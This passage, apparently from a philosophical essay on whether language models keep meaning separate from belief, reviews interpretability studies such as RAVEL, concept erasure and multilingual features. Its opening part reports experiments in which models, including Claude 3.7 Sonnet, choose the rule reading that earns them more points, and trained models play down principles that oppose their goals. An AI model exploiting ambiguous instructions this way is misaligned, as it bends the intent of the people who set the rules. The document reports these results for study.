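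A second experiment is more relevant to literal meaning because its rules could be parsed in two ways. In one card game, a player earns 10 points if the card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. Suppose the model draws a black heart with an H on it. If the H alone is enough, the card meets the condition and earns 10 points. If the card must also be diamond-shaped, it doesn't meet the condition and earns 90. The model's goal was to get as many points as possible.

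Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a version in which the point values were reversed. A model that always read the rule the same way would choose the reading worth more points half the time, for a score of 50, while one that always chose that reading would score 100. Several large models scored above 50, but even the highest scorer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far from 100. In one example, Claude first worked out that its card earned 10 points. It then noted that it was supposed to get the maximum, listed both readings, and argued for the one worth 90.

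If that text reflects how the model reached its answer, the goal acted after the model had found both structures. Written reasoning can be misleading, but another result supports this interpretation. When the facts allowed only the lower payout, all the larger models accepted it in more than 90 per cent of cases. If the goal had distorted their reading in general, they should have made more mistakes in their own favour. A similar experiment with tax rules is harder to interpret, because many models thought the government would prefer people to pay less.

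These results suggest that clearer instructions can often correct a model, since removing the ambiguity usually removed the loophole. The content of an instruction can matter much more than its phrasing. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that rewording users' instructions had practically no effect on unsanctioned behaviour in its tests, whereas instructions about when to escalate a problem had large effects. Goals that come from training may be harder to correct with instructions. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that models trained towards one preference increasingly misinterpreted or played down written principles that opposed it. The models' written reasoning doesn't reveal whether they had misunderstood the principles or were making excuses.

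Choi and colleagues put the goal in the prompt, which makes it part of the input, so their experiments don't test encapsulation. A model may also not adopt a goal stated in its prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that, in four tasks, verbal incentives made no real difference to the model's behaviour when they only restated an objective it already had. If researchers change the task along with the goal, they may also confuse the two effects. According to *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), asking a model to do something different with the same facts changes how strongly its attention heads affect each other.

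There is therefore very little direct evidence about literal meaning. None of these experiments gave a model a goal by training or steering and then measured how it represented the meaning of a sentence. The danger words that appear while a trained assistant reads about a painkiller overdose don't show a change in literal meaning, because the model may be reacting to a message it has understood correctly.

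## Do shared representations rule out separation?

One could argue that a language model has no language module, because a module needs machinery of its own and the same neurons in the model serve both language and belief. If sound, this argument would settle the question without further experiments on beliefs or goals.

The claim about neurons is only partly true. Han and colleagues found that the few neurons most important for grammar were rarely important for anything else, but that the overlap was much greater when they included more neurons. Nobody has identified the neurons that compute the meanings of whole sentences, so it is unclear how many also help store or recall facts.

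Even if every neuron served both linguistic competence and belief, the two could still be separable, unless a module had to consist of whole neurons. A network can keep two kinds of information separate without dedicating a neuron to either.

### Two quantities in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it takes part in representing several unrelated things. One reason models have such neurons is superposition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes superposition as the way a model represents a vast number of features with finite resources. A feature here is a direction that stands for something. A layer with 4,096 neurons has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but a model needs to represent far more people, places and properties than that. It can fit more directions if they are only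 roughly at right angles, and this causes little confusion as long as few of them are active at once.

Two neurons and two quantities are enough to show why shared neurons don't rule out separation. Let m be the strength of some meaning and b the strength of some belief. Each unit of m adds 1/√2, or about 0.71, to both neurons. Each unit of b adds 0.71 to the first neuron and subtracts 0.71 from the second. If m = 2 and b = 1, the activities are:

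first neuron = (m + b) / √2 = 3 / √2 ≈ 2.12

second neuron = (m − b) / √2 = 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71

Later layers can recover both quantities exactly. Adding the two activities and dividing by √2 gives m, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives b.

If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, the recovered values become m = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The meaning loses three quarters of its strength, and the belief changes sign, as if the model now rejected what it used to accept. Setting the second neuron to zero would also change both. The researcher might conclude that this network cannot lose the belief and keep the meaning.

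The researcher could instead project out the belief direction, which means removing the part of the activity along it. This subtracts 0.71 from the first neuron's activity and adds 0.71 to the second's, so both end up at 1.41. The recovered values are then m = 2 and b = 0, so the belief is gone and the meaning is intact, even though each neuron encoded both.

### When removing a belief damages the meaning

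The projection worked perfectly because the two directions were at right angles. If they were 60 degrees apart, removing everything along the belief direction would also remove a quarter of the meaning, and m would fall from 2 to 1.5. In general, the share of the meaning that survives is:

surviving share = 1 − cos²(angle between the directions)

At 84 degrees, the loss is about 1 per cent, so the slight overlaps that superposition requires may not matter much individually. Removing thousands of beliefs could still do serious damage, because the small losses may add up.

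Separation can also fail when the directions for meaning and belief are at right angles, because later neurons can combine the two. Suppose a later neuron outputs m + b − 2, or zero if that number is negative, where m is the strength of a meaning and b is the strength of a belief. While b is 1, the neuron outputs 1 when m is 2 and 0 when m is 1. If a researcher removes the belief by setting b to 0, the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. Its output then no longer distinguishes the two strengths of meaning, although the earlier layer still represents them intact.

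Such a neuron counts against encapsulation if it is part of the semantic component, because a belief then affects how that component processes meaning. If the neuron instead helps the model choose an answer, it belongs with the central systems, where Fodor expected meaning and belief to combine.

Giving meaning and belief their own neurons wouldn't guarantee encapsulation either. Suppose one neuron carries only meaning, m, another carries only belief, b, and a meaning neuron in the next layer computes m + 0.5b. With m = 2, raising b from 1 to 3 raises that neuron's output from 2.5 to 3.5. Disabling the belief neuron would leave most of the meaning in place, but in normal operation the meaning neuron uses belief every time it runs.

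### Neural reuse

The claim that a module needs machinery of its own comes from neuroscience, and corresponds to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong localisation. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues instead that most cortical regions of any size take part in tasks from several domains, so mental systems and brain structures don't match up one to one. This is known as neural reuse. Broca's area, for example, was once thought to be devoted to producing speech, but it also plays a role in recognising other people's actions, putting actions in order and imagining movements.

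A cortical region contains many neurons, so two tasks can share a region without sharing many of its cells. This may partly explain why other neuroscientists can still describe a language network that does not respond to arithmetic or music. In a language model, researchers can check individual neurons and directions, so they don't have to infer sharing from whole regions.

If Anderson is right, the brain's language system lacks one of Fodor's nine marks of modularity, but it could still count as a module because Fodor required only most of them. Carruthers dropped strong localisation from his definition of a module, so he allows modules to share parts. However, he also gave up encapsulation in Fodor's sense, so his account doesn't show that modules with shared parts would be encapsulated.

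Fodor did have a reason to expect modules to have their own circuits. He thought that restrictions on the flow of information often come with distinct brain structures. If every process had free access to all the available data, he would expect no clear division of labour in the brain. On this reasoning, shared circuitry suggests that information flows freely but does not prove it.

Separate neurons are an unreliable sign of encapsulation in a transformer, because one component can still read another's output from the residual stream. Counting shared neurons doesn't measure encapsulation, which depends on how information flows between components.

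### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested how cleanly the directions separate in a real model, Llama 2 7B, by measuring how well researchers can change one attribute of a thing without changing the others. The tests covered cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, the researchers ran the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced part of its activity at "Paris" with the matching part from "Tokyo is a large city". If that part represents the continent and nothing else, the model should now answer "Asia" but, with the same replacement, still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

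They scored each method on how often it changed the intended attribute (cause) and how often the other attributes stayed the same (isolation):

score = (cause + isolation) / 2

A method that did nothing would score about 50, because it would leave the other attributes unchanged but never change the intended one. Several methods did no better. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to undo superposition by rewriting a layer's activity in terms of many more features, scored 48.6 per cent on cases that were not used in training. The best method that chose among individual neurons scored 53.7, and the best method that searched for directions scored 60.1. Directions therefore separated the attributes better than neurons did, as in the two-neuron example, but still far from perfectly.

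The results for cities were better, at 73.4 per cent, but they also show a trade-off. The table compares distributed alignment search, which learns directions that change the intended attribute, with a multi-task version that also learns to leave the other attributes unchanged. All figures are percentages for cities not used to train the methods.

| Attribute | Cause, ordinary search | Isolation, ordinary search | Cause, multi-task search | Isolation, multi-task search |
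|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Average of six attributes | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The ordinary search usually changed the city's country as intended, but it also changed most of the city's other attributes. The multi-task search left the other attributes unchanged about nine times in ten, but it changed the intended attribute less often than the ordinary search did. On prompts with new wording, it changed a city's language only 20.0 per cent of the time.

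Some pairs of attributes were much harder to separate than others. A city's language could be separated from its continent but not from its country, and every method trained on the attributes had this difficulty. The model may store country and language together. Alternatively, later layers may compute the language from the country, in which case changing the country would also change the language, even if each had its own direction.

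*RAVEL* counts this as a failure, but it could be a sign of a functioning belief. Someone who came to believe that Paris was in Japan would have some reason to expect Parisians to speak Japanese. By the working definition, a belief takes part in inference, so a planted claim that did not affect related answers would be a poor candidate for a belief.

The amount of separation also depends on the layer. When Huang and colleagues changed a city's country, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, halfway through the model. Someone who looked only at layer 8 might wrongly conclude that the attributes could not be separated at all.

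Later work has improved on some of these results without removing the trade-off. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, found that researchers could generally isolate the attributes of cities in newer models, though less well in Llama 3.1. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the same test to sparse autoencoders. It tests whether a model can be made to place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. An autoencoder in *AdaptiveK* (2025) had an isolation score of 0.65, which was better than its rivals, but other attributes still often changed. *C²R* (2026) reports a training method that makes autoencoders less likely to split one concept across several features. Their *RAVEL* scores stayed about the same, so the method did not make it easier to change one attribute alone.

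These experiments mostly separate one belief from another. Someone could be wrong about a city's country, continent or time zone and still use its name in the same way. The physical objects in *RAVEL* would be more useful for separating meaning from belief. Their attributes include category, such as animal or plant, which is arguably part of what a word like "dog" means, and usual colour, which is a belief about the world. If researchers could reliably change the colour a model assigns to an object without changing the category, but not the reverse, that would suggest that the category is more basic in the model.

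### Erasing a concept

Researchers can also try to remove an attribute instead of replacing it. Concept erasure looks for a set of directions such that, once they have been projected out, a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept. If the rows of W are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, and h is the original activity, the result is:

erased activity = (I − WᵀW)h

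Here I is the matrix that leaves activity unchanged, so the formula subtracts the part of h that lies along the chosen directions. The projection in the two-neuron example is the simplest case.

Huang and colleagues tested an erasure method that finds directions to remove by training against a classifier that learns to recover the concept from what remains. They then used these directions to swap attributes. The method scored 48.8 per cent on new entities and 50.9 per cent on new prompts, about the same as making no change at all. When used to change the language associated with new cities, it made the intended change 48.0 per cent of the time and left the other attributes unchanged only 44.6 per cent of the time.

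The isolation may be poor partly because attributes are correlated. If a city is represented as being in France, a classifier can use that to predict that its people speak French. To make the language undetectable, the method therefore has to remove much of the information about the country too. A classifier may also use information that the model doesn't, and erasing that information makes the classifier fail without changing the model's answers.

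LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, calculates the erasure with a formula instead of using adversarial training. It guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the edited activity. However, the erasure may also damage other concepts, and a non-linear part of the network, such as an MLP, may still detect traces of the removed one. A test of dissociation that used LEACE would have to check for both problems.

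### One concept in three languages

The strongest evidence that models share representations of meaning comes from work on several human languages. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. These features activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

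The researchers could change the relation, the concept and the language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small". When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". When they replaced the features for the question's language, it gave the same answer in a different language. The features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese.

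These swaps show that the model can represent a concept independently of the words used to express it. A semantic component would presumably need something similar. But the swap to synonyms began to work only at about four times the features' normal activity, and the researchers used six times, so Grant and colleagues' warning about activity outside the normal range applies.

The concepts were not perfectly neutral between languages. Features for "large" had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages, which suggests that English was the model's default. Anthropic also found that larger models share more circuitry between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar arrangement, with shared representations in the inner layers and separate processing for each language near the end. Changing a small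 set of late features was enough to change the output language.

The separation here is between a concept and the choice of language, which differs from the separation between meaning and belief. A model that can say "large" in French without changing the concept might still use its beliefs whenever it works out what a French sentence means. The example of opposites can't test this, because anyone who knows the meanings of "small" and "large" knows that they are opposites without needing any belief about the world.

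### Damaging what languages share

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, damaged the shared and separate parts instead of swapping concepts. They used six models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese or French, and calculated how important each weight was for each language:

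importance = size of the weight × total size of its gradients during training

They added up the three scores to find a shared core, then set the top 1 per cent of weights to zero. They also disabled weights that ranked much higher for one language than for the other two.

Losing the core raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5 7B on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to about 3.79 million. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have produced a perplexity of about 150,000. Damaging the weights for a single language did much less harm and left the model broadly working.

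The team then used the models' activity to predict the brain activity of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Disabling the core reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by an average of 60.32 per cent. Disabling the weights for one language had smaller effects, which were greatest for native speakers of that language. English and French overlapped more with each other than with Chinese.

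These results are good evidence that a network can have a shared core and still contain more specialised parts, but they are little help in deciding whether language can be separated from belief. The team chose the core weights for their importance in predicting the next word of a novel, which takes grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world. The team didn't test the model's beliefs through questions, which would have been pointless because a model that predicts text worse than blind guessing can't answer questions about facts either.

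The damage may also have been too general to reveal a language core. A few unusually influential weights could have caused it, much as a few unusually active neurons might explain the effects of the lesions that Hanna and colleagues criticised. Cui and colleagues compared the core with randomly chosen weights, but this can't rule out that possibility. They suggest disabling different proportions of the core and comparing models that have lost the same amount of general ability. A milder lesion might also leave a model with enough language to answer questions about what it knows.

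### Is a shared concept a shared belief?

Meaning holists could accept all this and still deny that meaning and belief are separate. If a concept consists of the beliefs it figures in, then a feature for trains is itself a set of beliefs about trains. A semantic component that used the feature would be using those beliefs, even if researchers had separated the component's directions from others.

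Beckmann and Queloz instead treat concepts as features and facts as connections between features. A model represents the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player through a learned connection between a feature for Jordan and a feature for basketball players. The model could have learned a different connection, and a researcher could in principle remove this one without removing either feature. On this view, two beliefs can share a concept just as two sentences can share a word.

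Holists could draw on Beckmann and Queloz's account of what makes something a concept. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers raised the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take such effects as evidence that the feature represents the bridge, because the model uses it and it causes behaviour related to the bridge. A holist can point out that this behaviour includes saying that the bridge is in San Francisco and is orange. If the feature is about the bridge because of what it makes the model say, these beliefs may be part of what makes it a concept of the bridge.

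There are two ways to resist this. One is to say that only some connections matter to the concept, which requires the principled division that Quine thought nobody could provide. The other is to say that the concept depends on having enough connections, but not on any particular one. Someone who thinks the Golden Gate Bridge is grey could still have a concept of it if they knew enough else about it. Like Davidson's argument, this reply allows a model to keep the concept after losing a few beliefs about the bridge, but not after losing all of them.

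Differences between languages roughly test the claim that a shared concept is a shared belief. If a model used the same concepts in two languages, and those concepts consisted of beliefs, it should know the same things in both. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, describe models that can answer a multi-step factual question in English but fail when asked the same question in another language. A claim that guides a model's answers only in English at best partly meets the working definition of a belief, even if the model has the relevant concepts in both languages. But the model may have the belief and be unable to access it in the other language, or it may fail at one of the steps for some other reason. The result is therefore evidence against simply equating concepts with beliefs, but it does not refute holism.

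Holism also has less bearing on encapsulation than it seems to. Suppose researchers plant the belief that Dutch trains have telescopes on their roofs, and the semantic component's output for the sentence about Marta stays exactly the same. A strict holist would say that the concept of a train has changed, because the model now believes something new about trains. But the output is unchanged, so the new belief has not affected how the component processed the sentence. If the output did change so that the component treated the telescope as part of the train, the belief would have influenced the component whether or not holism was true.
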